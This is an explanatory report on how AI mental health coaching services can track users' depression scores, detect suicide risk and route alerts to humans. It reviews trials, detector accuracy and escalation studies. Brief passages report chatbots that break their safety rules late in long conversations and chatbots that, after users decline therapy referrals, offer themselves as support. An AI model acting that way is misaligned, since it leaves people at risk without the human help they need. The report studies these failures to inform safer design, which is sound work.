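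Some of the link between early contact and faster improvement could also come from when patients are measured, even if the contact had no effect. A service can record an improvement only when it measures a patient's score, and a patient who speaks to the care manager in week 3 has an extra, earlier chance to register a lower one. The analysis left out anyone who had no further contact within 24 weeks, so it does not cover people who lost contact straight away.

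The finding on consultation is the weaker of the two. In *Unpacking collaborative depression care*, Bao, Druss and colleagues (2015) had used the same registry to study consultations during the first eight weeks, and found an odds ratio of 1.11, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.33. Perhaps the later window gives a better result because a consultation in week 10 responds to a lack of progress, whereas one in week 2 cannot. That would fit the theory of stepped care, but it is safer to treat the finding as tentative because the result changes with the choice of weeks.

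An AI service can easily contact every user by the four-week deadline, but an automated message may not help as much as a care manager's call.

### Sorting the list

Rollman, Herbeck Belnap and colleagues (2017) tested a partly online form of collaborative care in *Effectiveness of Online Collaborative Care for Treating Mood and Anxiety Disorders*. They recruited 704 patients with depression or anxiety from 26 primary care offices around Pittsburgh. Most received an eight-session computer course in CBT, with or without an online support group, while 101 had usual care from their doctors. The care managers were college graduates with mental health research experience. They tracked patients' progress on the course's website, emailed encouragement, and telephoned people who were not improving or not logging in.

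The care managers met a psychiatrist and a primary care doctor for an hour a week. To make use of the hour, the team built a registry that could sort patients by the date they entered the trial, by last contact, and by highest PHQ-9 or GAD-7 score. These orderings closely match the Reach Out rules on new patients, overdue patients and high scores.

After six months, patients who took the course without the support group had depression scores 2.4 points lower than those in usual care, on a scale whose standard deviation in the trial was about 6. The support group added no measurable benefit. Everyone who took the course also had a care manager and the weekly review, so the trial cannot show how much the sorting contributed.

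A review list needs more than one sort order. Patients filled in the PHQ-9 at the start of each computer session, but about one in six of those offered the course never completed a session, so care managers had no course scores for them. Sorting by highest score would have put these patients at the bottom of the list or left them off it, while sorting by longest time since last contact could bring them to the top.

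People who ignore a program may still answer a telephone call. Only 37% of patients finished all eight sessions, but 86% of everyone in the trial completed the six-month assessment, for which researchers telephoned them and paid them $15.

### Trials of the trigger itself

The evidence from Doncaster, Washington and Pittsburgh does not settle whether singling out patients who are doing badly helps them. In *Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety*, Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues (2018) tested this in eight English health trusts. They randomly assigned 77 therapists, who treated 2,233 patients, to work with or without automatic warnings about such patients.

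All the therapists collected the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at every session and could see the scores on a graph. For the feedback group, the graph also showed how earlier patients with the same starting score had usually progressed. When a patient's score rose above the range expected to hold 80% of such patients, the software displayed a red signal. The therapist was supposed to discuss it with the patient, look for what was hindering progress, and give the case priority in supervision. Training took six and a half hours.

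This kind of trigger is better designed than a fixed cut-off because it compares patients with others who started at a similar score, which separates those who are improving from those who are not. The training exercise's cut-off of 15 would flag a patient who is doing well, having come down from 24 to 16, and miss one who has stayed at 13 for two months.

Across all patients, feedback made no statistically significant difference to symptoms. Among those not on track, it lowered depression scores by 0.23 standard deviations and anxiety scores by 0.19. Without feedback, the odds that one of these patients would get reliably worse were 1.73 times as high. Feedback did not significantly change the proportion who got reliably better. The signals seem to have worked mainly as a safety system should, by preventing decline.

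The control group also had routine scores, graphs and regular supervision, so the comparison is an unusually clean test of the expected range, the signal and a day's training. Delgadillo and colleagues had no data on whether therapists took flagged cases to their supervisors, so the benefit may have come from the conversation with the patient rather than from supervision. They classed 1,288 patients, or 58%, as not on track, perhaps because patients averaged six sessions and could cross the threshold on either of two scales. When software flags more than half the caseload, a supervisor still has to decide whom to discuss first.

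Other trials also found benefits, but smaller ones. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* reviews eleven meta-analyses, the largest of which pooled 58 studies. In that analysis, feedback reduced symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations overall and by 0.17 in patients not on track, and slightly fewer patients dropped out. Some of the analyses found effects of 0.35 to 0.49 when therapists of patients not on track also had tools for working out what was wrong. The evidence on these tools conflicts, as Delgadillo and colleagues point out, so the larger figures may not be reliable.

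A signal also has to reach someone who uses it. *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* describes a trial in which feedback helped patients who were not on track only when their therapists reported using it. Therapists who use feedback may also be better in other ways, so the trial doesn't prove that using it made the difference, but warnings probably don't help if therapists ignore them.

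Measuring symptoms without a rule for acting on the results looks less promising. *Depression follow-up monitoring with the PHQ-9* reports a trial in 141 general practices in England and Wales. A researcher gave patients in the monitoring group a first PHQ-9, and their doctors or nurses were to repeat it at a later appointment. At 12 weeks, monitoring had made no difference to depression. At 26 weeks, the monitoring group had better quality of life, and the trial could not rule out a difference in depression.

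Only 40.9% of the monitored patients had a follow-up score recorded. *Monitoring depression with the PHQ-9 in primary care*, a companion interview study, explains that patients received a sheet with feedback on their scores and possible treatments to raise with their doctor. The pandemic also disrupted the trial. The result could mean that monitoring does little in general practice, or that the practices did too little of it to show whether it helps. The design depended on patients returning and busy doctors remembering, and there was no list of patients who had not been measured.

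### Changing treatment before it fails

The trial most like an AI service among these took place at an internet psychiatry clinic in Stockholm. *Proof of Concept for an Adaptive Treatment Strategy to Prevent Failures* (Forsell, Jernelöv and colleagues, 2019) describes a nine-week online course of CBT for 251 people with insomnia. Therapists supported them by text message for at most 15 minutes a week. In the fourth week, a partly automated tool used patients' early data to identify 102 people whose treatment was likely to fail. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to continue as before and half to receive adapted treatment.

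Adapted treatment began with a telephone interview of about half an hour, in which the therapist asked what was making the course difficult. The therapist could then offer calls, printed materials or more reminders, but no new therapy. The odds of failure in this group were a third of those in the group whose treatment stayed the same. Twenty-four patients in the adapted group halved their insomnia scores, compared with 13 in the other group. The extra work took about 14 minutes per patient per week for the remaining five weeks.

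Patients tend to be flagged when they are doing badly, and they often improve afterwards whether or not anybody helps. A service that only compares flagged patients before and after a supervisor's call will therefore credit the call with some recovery that would have happened anyway. The Stockholm researchers randomised people after the tool had flagged them, so this recovery affected both groups equally.

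The trial was small, had no long-term follow-up and excluded people with depression. The therapists also knew which patients the tool had flagged as likely to fail, and may have tried harder with them or given up sooner. Still, it is the best evidence here for a low-cost arrangement in which software delivers most of the treatment, a rule identifies patients who are struggling and a human phones them.

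Forsell and colleagues also measured how therapists divided their time when no rule directed it. At-risk patients whose treatment continued unchanged received 24 minutes less attention over the course than patients who were doing well. The at-risk patients completed fewer modules, so their therapists had less to reply to. An AI coach that only replies to messages is an extreme case of this, since it gives no attention to a user who writes nothing.

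A patient who is flagged may still improve, though. Lucock, Halstead and colleagues (2015), in *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice*, found that about 20% of patients who were reliably worse at the fourth session later improved reliably. The numbers were small, but some people feel worse before they feel better, for instance when therapy brings up painful memories. This favours a rule that prompts a conversation over one that changes the treatment automatically.

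### A rule for an AI service

Suppose an AI coach offers eight weeks of guided self-help for depression, and 200 people start in the same week. Each week the service asks them to fill in the PHQ-9 on a form, separately from the chat. Every Monday a database query puts a user on the supervisor's list if any of these is true:

- the latest score is 15 or more
- after four weeks the score is still 10 or more and has fallen by less than six points, the change that Delgadillo and colleagues count as reliable
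- the user has not completed a questionnaire for 14 days, however much they have been chatting
- the user has asked for a human

Alerts about suicide or other emergencies work separately and within minutes. This list is for problems that develop over weeks. At the end of week 4, five invented users might look like this:

| User | Weekly PHQ-9 scores | Messages to the coach | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
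| Ana | 16, 13, 11, 8 | Most days | No |
| Ben | 14, 14, 13, 13 | Most days | Yes, little change in four weeks |
| Carla | 22, 20, 18, 15 | Twice a week | Yes, score of 15 |
| Dev | 17, 15, none, none | Every night | Yes, no score for 14 days |
| Ellen | 18, 19, none, none | None since week 2 | Yes, no score for 14 days |

The supervisor reviews Carla's case in a few seconds because she has improved by seven points and needs no change. A rule based on expected progress would probably have left her off the review list. Ben's case takes longer because the treatment isn't working and he should hear about other options, even though he is pleasant and talkative, his scores never reach 15, and the coach may have nothing unusual to report.

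Dev would be easy to miss in a registry sorted by last contact, because he was in contact last night. The registry needs separate dates for the last message and the last score. His nightly conversations could mean that he finds the coach helpful, or that he is getting worse and relying on it too much. The supervisor can read the conversations and ask him about them to find out.

Ellen's scores were rising and her last one was high when she stopped completing questionnaires, so there is nothing new to read. The coach messages her three days after the first missed questionnaire, and after a week the service tries a text message or email in case she has deleted the app. By day 14 a person phones her. If she doesn't answer, they try again at a different time of day and record each attempt, following the Reach Out manual. The service's own messages do not restart the count of days. Only a completed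 questionnaire or a conversation with a human takes her off the list, since staff can't tell much about how she is from a one-word reply to a reminder. If nobody can reach her, the supervisor may want to contact her doctor, which is much simpler if the service asked for the doctor's details and her permission when she signed up.

Suppose 140 of the 200 users have a recent score, of whom 90 are doing well and 50 are on the list, and the other 60 have stopped responding. A dashboard that counts only people with recent scores will show that 64% are doing well, but the service knows this about only 90 of the 200, or 45%. The 64% would hold for all 200 only if those who stopped responding were doing as well as the rest, and the experience of Doncaster and Newham suggests that they are not.

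That puts 110 people on the list, more than half of those who started, so the supervisor has to rank them. Silent users whose last score was high or rising should get the first calls. Those who left with a score of 5 can wait, and some will have left because they feel better. The service can call a few of them to estimate how many.

The thresholds in this example come from services with human workers, and users of an AI coach may drop out more readily or answer questionnaires differently. A company could test the rule much as Forsell and colleagues tested theirs, by randomly assigning flagged users to receive either a human call or the usual automated messages. Someone would have to telephone both groups for the final scores, because users who had stopped responding would otherwise be missing from the results too. Anyone with signs of suicide risk should get a human call regardless of their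 assigned group.

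## Detecting a crisis in an AI conversation

If someone tells an AI coach on a Saturday night that they are going to kill themselves, Monday's review list is too late, so a service also needs alarms that work within minutes. In the designs that companies have published, a second AI model usually checks the conversation first.

### From message to alert

Grow Therapy's coaching tool is a typical example. As Scult and colleagues describe it, each message goes to two language models at once. One writes the coach's reply while the other checks the message for signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis, violence from a partner or a medical emergency. The service then acts on the second model's rating:

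- If there is no concern, the user simply gets the coach's reply.
- At a lower level of concern, the coach checks in with the user and suggests resources. It might ask someone who describes fights with a partner whether they feel safe at home.
- At a higher level, such as active suicidal thoughts, the service pauses the conversation, shows the number of the American crisis line 988 and notifies the user's therapist.

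The second model reads messages in context instead of searching for keywords. A keyword filter would flag "this commute is killing me" and could miss a user who writes "unalive" or never mentions suicide.

A careful check of every message takes time and computing power, so some detectors work in two stages. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the detector in Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. A fast model flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model then confirms or rejects each flag. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar two-stage detector built by Sword Health. Its second stage filters out metaphors, exaggeration and accounts of past events.

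Suppose the first stage catches 98% of crises and wrongly flags 5% of other conversations, and the second confirms 95% of the real flags and 10% of the false ones. Together they catch 93% of crises and wrongly flag 0.5% of other conversations. The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it can't catch a crisis that the first stage missed.

Companies also differ in how their products respond when they detect a possible crisis. Ash displays a banner with crisis resources and continues the conversation under closer monitoring. Anthropic's Claude chatbot shows a similar banner, including for fiction about suicide. According to an Anthropic help page, a separate detection system triggers it. Sword Health's detector instead gives the chatbot a crisis protocol to follow in its next reply. Psychologists rated the replies in simulated conversations that contained risk. The protocol raised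 the estimated chance of a proper response from 62.9% to 88.5% with OpenAI's GPT-5-chat, and from 28.3% to 87.5% with the open model Qwen3.5-27B.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative as a contact. When software detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. Trained staff review the situation before OpenAI sends any notice, and the company aims to finish that review within an hour.

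### Why most alarms can be false

Sensitivity is the share of crises that trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of conversations without a crisis that do not trigger one. A supervisor looking at an alert needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that come from real crises. This value depends heavily on how common crises are.

A hypothetical service has 10,000 conversations a day, of which 20 involve a real crisis. Its detector has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, so it catches 18 of the 20 crises. It also raises false alarms in about 200 (2%) of the other 9,980 conversations. The supervisor gets about 218 alerts a day, and only 18 of them, or about 8%, involve a real crisis.

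If specificity rises to 99.8%, there are about 20 false alarms, so the supervisor gets about 38 alerts, of which 18 (47%) are real. Raising sensitivity to 100% instead would find the two missed crises but leave the positive predictive value at 9%. When crises are rare, almost every conversation is ordinary, so even a small change in specificity greatly changes the supervisor's workload.

### Moving the threshold

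A better detector can improve specificity without missing more crises. If a service changes only the alarm threshold of an existing detector, reducing false alarms means missing more crises, and vice versa. The settings below are invented and all use the same 10,000 conversations.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Crises missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
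| Low | 95% | 95% | 1 | 499 | 4% |
| Middle | 90% | 98% | 2 | 200 | 8% |
| High | 70% | 99.8% | 6 | 20 | 41% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds four more crises but adds 180 false alarms, or 45 for each additional crisis. Lowering it from middle to low finds one more crisis and adds about 300 false alarms. Showing 300 needless banners may be acceptable to find one suicidal person, but 300 paused conversations or worried calls from a therapist are much harder to justify. A service can therefore set a low threshold for showing the banner and a higher one for pausing the conversation.

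False alarms also add up for each user. If errors fall at random, someone who has 100 conversations a year has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm at 98% specificity, and an 18% chance at 99.8%. But the errors are probably not random, and people who often talk about distress, the people the service is for, will get more than their share. Grow Therapy found that its own detector was sending users with panic symptoms to crisis resources, and adjusted its thresholds.

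A crisis detector also needs a rule for uncertain cases. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that treats any uncertain fact as a sign of danger. Two trainee clinical psychologists agreed on rules for chatbot replies, such as requiring a crisis resource whenever the user shows signs of a crisis. A language model extracted facts from each conversation, and software applied the rules to them. Measured against the clinicians' labels, the system had a false crisis alarm rate of 48.1%, compared with 28.4% when the same language model applied the rules itself.

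The researchers also tested the system on 500 borderline health questions that most AI filters on a panel had judged harmless. After they revised the rules and the instructions for extracting facts, the share of replies it blocked rose from 6% to 16%. Only six of the 50 extra blocked replies resulted from the clinicians' rule changes, and the rest resulted from the reworded instructions. A service that edits a detector's instructions should therefore measure its false alarms again, even if the clinical policy has barely changed. The clinicians saw the increase in blocked replies and kept the cautious setting. That choice is defensible, but Lyu and colleagues have no evidence that it catches crises a less cautious setting would miss.

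### How often chatbot users show signs of crisis

The most prominent figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent and 0.01% contain signs of psychosis or mania.

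OpenAI had to detect these conversations to count them, so false alarms could distort the estimates too. If its method wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users without suicidal intent, those errors alone would produce an apparent rate of 0.10%, two-thirds of the published figure. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot, but it does not publish the sensitivity or specificity of its method. The estimates are good enough to show that a large service will encounter many people in danger, but not to calculate how many of its alerts would be correct.

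A mental health app should expect a higher rate. In a study by Stamatis and colleagues, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, or 1%. This isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figure, because it counts conversations instead of weekly users and includes self-harm without suicidal intent. At a rate of 1%, the hypothetical detector with 98% specificity would do better, and 31% of its alerts would be real.

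### Accuracy on test messages

The highest published accuracy comes from some of the easiest tests. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a crisis filter from the health technology company Verily had 99.0% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity on 1,800 simulated messages. But 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the harmless ones were about things like appointments, insurance and test results. The two clinicians who labelled the messages agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that few were hard to judge.

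On 794 messages from an outside dataset about suicide and self-harm, sensitivity remained high at 98.2%, but specificity fell to 85.9%. In the hypothetical service, with one message per conversation, that drop would raise false alarms from about 80 to about 1,400 a day.

Each message in a conversation is another chance for a false alarm. If errors are independent, a filter with 99.2% specificity per message would raise a false alarm in about 8% of ten-message conversations. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a company's figures are for messages or for whole conversations.

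General content filters are a poor substitute for a crisis detector. On Verily's messages, OpenAI's moderation filter raised only one false alarm but missed 523 of the 900 crises, partly because Verily's set included kinds of crisis, such as psychosis and neglect, that a general filter may not cover. On the outside dataset, the filter's sensitivity was 88.2%.

Sensitivity alone can also make a useless detector look perfect. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), two of the language models labelled every call as at risk. Their sensitivity was 100%, and they were right 52% of the time because about half the calls in that test were at risk. In the invented service, they would raise 10,000 alerts a day.

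### Accuracy with real users

The best evidence from real users comes from the Ash study, which audited 20,000 past conversations. A language model checked each one four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then reviewed the conversations that the model had flagged but the live detector had not.

The clinicians confirmed 80 real cases that the live detector had missed. The detector had caught 456 other conversations the judge flagged. Clinicians did not check those, but even if all were real, the detector caught at most 85% of the real cases the judge flagged. In 77 of the 80 missed cases, the chatbot itself had offered crisis resources. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

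One Ash user had made up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The live detector missed later messages that used only the code, but the chatbot recognised them and offered crisis resources. This is a good reason to train the chatbot itself to respond to risk, in addition to using a separate detector.

The audit also provides rare data on the effect of raising the threshold for clinician review. At first, clinicians reviewed any conversation that the detector had missed and the judge had flagged in at least one of its four readings. This produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so Stamatis and colleagues required three flags for the second half of the audit. In the first half, the stricter rule would have removed 318 of the 576 flagged conversations. In none of those 318 had someone at risk gone without crisis resources. The stricter rule therefore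 seems to add little risk, although a sample of that size cannot rule out a failure rate of almost 1%.

In the random sample of 600, the judge flagged all six real cases and five others, so 55% of its flags were correct. Because there were only six real cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The judge reads finished conversations, so its results do not show how well the live alarm works. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI. The users may also be unusual, since all of them had agreed to share their data.

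Other companies have published less. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, Alison Darcy, who founded the chatbot company Woebot, says that staff labelled conversations in each research study to check the sensitivity and specificity of Woebot's crisis detector, but she gives no results. Woebot also told users repeatedly that it was not a crisis service and that nobody was reading their messages in real time. Scult and colleagues report that changing Grow Therapy's thresholds reduced needless alarms without making detection worse, but they give no sensitivity or specificity for the live alarm.

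All these studies measure whether a detector agrees with clinicians about a text. They don't show whether the alarms prevented suicide attempts. Clinicians are also an imperfect standard. The two trainees who worked with Lyu and colleagues gave the same severity rating to only 59 of 94 messages, and Nelson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians did only slightly better than chance at detecting crises.

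### When risk emerges gradually

A detector can correctly flag a conversation as risky but do so late. Areias and colleagues had psychologists mark the point at which risk appeared in simulated conversations between a chatbot and an AI playing the patient. Sword Health's detector had 92% sensitivity and 85% specificity when judged on whole conversations, but only 57% sensitivity when judged message by message.

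Much of the gap was in timing. Across 264 conversations with risk, the detector first raised the alarm at the same message as the psychologists in 55%, one message late in 14%, and two or more late in 21%. It missed the risk entirely in about 8%. When more than one psychologist saw risk in a conversation, they placed its start more than one message apart in a quarter of cases. Some of the detector's lateness is therefore ordinary disagreement about when risk began, but it was late far more often than it was early. If the alarm would come two messages late and the user stops writing after one, it is never raised.

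*SuiChat-CN* (2026) found a similar problem in Chinese group chats between people. Language models could filter out irrelevant conversations using 30% of the text. At that point they detected suicide attempts, the most dangerous category, poorly, and they did much better only with most of the conversation. A service that checks only the opening messages, or each message by itself, would miss many of these cases.

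Chatbots can also respond less safely in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then give an answer that breaks its safety rules many messages later. It adds that some harmful content was not blocked because OpenAI's classifiers underestimated its severity. In Anthropic's tests, its model Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk and in 86% of longer conversations. The tests of longer conversations also covered more behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, so length may not explain the whole difference.

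Warning signs can also emerge over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry earlier warning signs into later chats for a limited time. Together with new training, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% in difficult suicide and self-harm tests that ran over several conversations. OpenAI does not give the starting rate, so it is unknown how often responses were still unsafe.

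Psychosis is especially hard to judge from a single message. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, imagine a user who writes, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?" Advice to call the police or hide would be sensible for most people but could strengthen a delusion in someone with paranoid schizophrenia. The model cannot tell which user it has without knowing something about the person's history and state of mind, and it cannot observe the tone and expression that a psychiatrist would notice. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not test how often models get such cases wrong. Verily's filter caught at least 88% of the messages in every crisis category, including psychosis, but a message written to illustrate a symptom is much easier to recognise than a plausible story about a cartel.

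### A single alarm or a combined score

An alarm treats one sign as enough, whereas a combined score weighs several. Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health*, propose such a score to help supervisors decide which therapy sessions to review first:

Urgency = (0.40 × risk + 0.35 × severity + 0.25 × inexperience) × (1 + volatility)

Risk, symptom severity and the therapist's inexperience each run from 0 to 1. Volatility measures how sharply the emotional tone changes from one sentence to the next. A session that scores above 0.7 goes to a supervisor immediately, and one that scores from 0.4 to 0.7 gets priority in the normal review cycle.

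The formula can rank a long queue, and it rightly places a high-risk patient higher when the therapist is a novice. But because it adds the parts together, low values can offset a high one. Suppose a patient has a risk of 0.9, a severity of 0.3, a very experienced therapist (inexperience 0.1) and a steady tone. The score is 0.49, so the case waits for the normal cycle. Even a patient with the maximum risk would score only 0.40 if the other values were zero. The volatility term doesn't raise the score of someone who calmly describes a plan to die.

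Sharma and colleagues avoid the worst of this by triggering an immediate alert, without scoring, for any session that includes suicidal thoughts or a disclosure of abuse. An AI service could do the same, using a single alarm for emergencies and a score to order the remaining cases. It would have to replace the score's term for the therapist's inexperience, perhaps with a measure of how little the AI has been tested on that kind of problem.

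Nobody has validated this score in clinical care. The researchers tested their system on 22 recorded screening interviews conducted by a virtual interviewer, and it identified risk correctly in 14. Five clinical supervisors rated the appropriateness of its urgency levels 3.9 out of 5. Volatility never rose above 0.02 in the interviews, so it barely affected the scores. The values for risk and severity came from the PHQ-8, a version of the PHQ-9 that leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. For now, a service would be safer using such a score to choose which conversations a supervisor reads first than to decide whether someone needs immediate help.

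## Who acts on an alert, and with what authority

An alert protects a user only if someone receives it, has time to deal with it and has the authority to change the user's care. Two Danish trials, together called Collabri Flex, provide the best available comparison between specialists who could only advise and specialists who could also treat.

### Advice compared with shared treatment

*The effects of collaborative care versus consultation liaison* (Curth, Hjorthøj and colleagues, 2023) describes the two trials, one of 389 adults with depression and one of 302 adults with anxiety disorders. Family doctors at 29 practices in and around Copenhagen referred the patients, and the researchers randomly assigned them to collaborative care or consultation liaison.

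In consultation liaison, the family doctor treated the patient as usual and could ask a care manager or psychiatrist for advice. These specialists had no contact with the patient after the first assessment. In collaborative care, the care managers also treated patients, seeing each one about nine times over nearly four months, mostly for CBT. The family doctor still prescribed any drugs and had to approve the treatment plan.

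The trials measured symptoms on the Beck inventories for depression and anxiety, each scored from 0 to 63. The researchers considered a four-point difference clinically relevant. The table shows how much lower scores were with collaborative care, adjusted for patients' starting scores, and gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Trial and outcome | After 6 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Depression trial, depression score | 5.6 (3.9 to 7.3) | 4.4 (2.8 to 6.1) |
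| Anxiety trial, anxiety score | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.5) | 1.2 (−0.3 to 2.7) |

*Collaborative Care Versus Consultation Liaison for Patients With Depression or Anxiety Disorders* reports the 18-month results. Its abstract gives 7.0 as the upper limit for depression, but the main text and results table give 6.1, which fits better because it puts 4.4 near the middle of the interval. At 18 months, 61% of the collaborative care group in the depression trial were in remission, compared with 49% of the consultation liaison group. In the anxiety trial, the difference in anxiety was small enough to be due to chance.

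The 18-month results are less certain than the earlier ones because the researchers added that follow-up after the trials had started, and only 58% of patients in the depression trial and 60% in the anxiety trial completed the main questionnaire. Patients in consultation liaison also saw private psychologists far more often, about seven times as often in the depression trial, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

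The better results in collaborative care can't be credited to the specialists' authority alone, because the two groups also received different treatment. Care managers gave collaborative care patients a course of therapy. Family doctors also received about $360 for each patient in collaborative care and $80 for each patient in consultation liaison, according to the trials' protocol, *Collaborative care vs consultation liaison for depression and anxiety disorders* (Curth, Brinck-Claussen and colleagues, 2019). The psychiatrist had a small part in treatment. Care managers discussed each patient with the psychiatrist 0.3 to 0.4 times on average, so at least six in ten patients were never discussed. Most of the benefit probably came from the care managers' own work.

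The trials provide more evidence about advice that people have to ask for. Family doctors could discuss any patient with a care manager, but they did so less for patients in consultation liaison. Across both groups, they contacted the psychiatrist for unscheduled advice only about twice a month. A clinician who is only allowed to advise on an AI service's users could easily never be asked. This is an inference from human care, and it applies to treatment over months. The trials excluded people at high risk of suicide, so they offer no evidence on emergencies.

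### From the alert to the first call

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) followed alerts from a chatbot called Sona. The study recruited 624 adults in April 2026 and another 650, all with at least mild symptoms, in July. Any answer above zero to the PHQ-9's question on death and self-harm raised an alert. For the July group, a language model also checked each finished conversation for suicidal thoughts.

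A user who triggered the questionnaire alert saw a message that listed crisis numbers and said a team member would be in touch. At the same time, the alert went to a shared Slack channel. The first clinician to take it posted an "eyes" emoji, so colleagues knew someone had the case, and phoned the user. If nobody answered, the clinician emailed a list of resources and tried up to three more times over three days. The software kept prompting the clinician until the outcome was recorded.

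Clinicians made half of their first attempts to reach people within about five minutes of an alert in April and seven minutes in July, and all of them within an hour. But they reached only 25 of the 81 people with alerts in April (31%). In July they added text messages and reached 73 of 172 (42%). Email drew only two replies from 56 people. Calling faster would have done little for the majority, who did not pick up.

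These times also leave out part of the wait. The language model checked a conversation only after it ended, so someone who mentioned suicide and kept writing for an hour would wait at least an hour for a response. In July, clinicians provided cover 24 hours a day, but only from Monday to Friday. The service could schedule its questionnaire for staffed hours, but it could not control when people told the chatbot something that raised an alert. Only three of the 234 questionnaire alerts came at a weekend, compared with eight of the 50 conversation alerts. Glasner and colleagues could calculate a response time for only 91 of the 284 July alerts, so the averages are a poor guide to response times at weekends.

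Only one of 365 alerts led to a call to emergency services. The participant had triggered an earlier alert on joining the study and did not respond to calls, emails or texts. Thirty days later the participant triggered another alert and this time answered by text, describing current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The participant declined to make a safety plan, and the clinician could not reach the emergency contact. The clinician then asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and police visited. The participant denied any intent to die and did not go to hospital.

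In April, 48 of the 56 people who never spoke to a clinician had at least one more conversation with Sona. The chatbot could have used that conversation to ask when a call would be convenient or whether the person preferred a text, and Glasner and colleagues suggest testing such prompts. They also acknowledge that some people may have been avoiding the call. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the calls prevented any harm.

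### Who should receive the alert

A treating therapist knows the patient and can change the treatment. At Grow Therapy, therapists receive alerts in an online portal, where they can also read the conversation. Among the Sona users whom clinicians reached and whose treatment status was known, most were already in mental health care, so many alerts could in principle go to someone who knows the person. But therapists are generally unavailable overnight and on weekends. Collaborative care has the same gap, since the AIMS Center expects psychiatric consultants to take unscheduled questions only during business hours.

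A central team can work in shifts. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, report on Cerebral, an American telehealth company. Software picked out possible crises in patients' messages to their clinicians and posted them to a team of crisis specialists. In October 2022, the daily median time from a patient's message to a specialist's triage was 8 to 13 minutes. Specialists usually took a minute or less, and the software accounted for the rest.

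Before the system, responses took more than nine hours on average. The improvement is probably real, but comparing an old average with a new median exaggerates it, because a few messages left overnight can greatly raise an average. The new figure also covers only the time until a specialist has looked at the message, which may be some time before anyone speaks to the patient.

Sending the user to a crisis line requires little of the service and works at any hour, but the user has to contact the line, and the service may never learn whether they did. The line may also be too busy to answer. According to figures cited by Swaminathan and colleagues, the American national line answered about 30% of chats and 56% of text messages in 2020. Those figures predate its relaunch as 988 and may not reflect its current performance.

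A friend or relative can go round and knock on the door, which none of the professionals can do. Under OpenAI's Trusted Contact option, the contact must accept the role within a week of the invitation. They receive a notice that self-harm came up, with encouragement to check in but no quotes from the chat. Even if OpenAI's staff approve the notice within an hour, the contact may not see it until morning. The contact might also be the person the user is afraid of, which is a good reason to let users choose and change the contact themselves.

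For a service whose users are already in therapy, it is probably best for a central team to make the first call and for the user's therapist to take over when next at work. The crisis line and the trusted contact can cover the time before the first call and the many cases when nobody answers.

### Users who do not want escalation

The people at highest risk may be the least willing to be passed to a human. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support, and asked them to rank possible responses to someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Immediately connecting the person to a human came first for 21.8% of participants and last for 24.8%. Support for crisis resources or a human handover was strongest among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past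 year and weakest among those with several signs of risk.

About a fifth (21.3%) said they used AI because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One worried that going into hospital would leave a husband with Alzheimer's disease without care, a practical problem that a phone number would not solve. The survey asked about a hypothetical conversation, though, and people may want something different in a real crisis, or be glad afterwards of help they did not want at the time.

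A clinician interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) said that simply giving out a crisis number can feel as if the AI is "hanging up" on the person. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), one person in crisis became frustrated when a chatbot kept recommending a helpline, and went to sleep without calling it. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) found in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that products differ greatly in how they respond to such a refusal. The chatbots that stopped suggesting outside help soonest tended to offer themselves as support instead, and newer versions stopped sooner than older ones.

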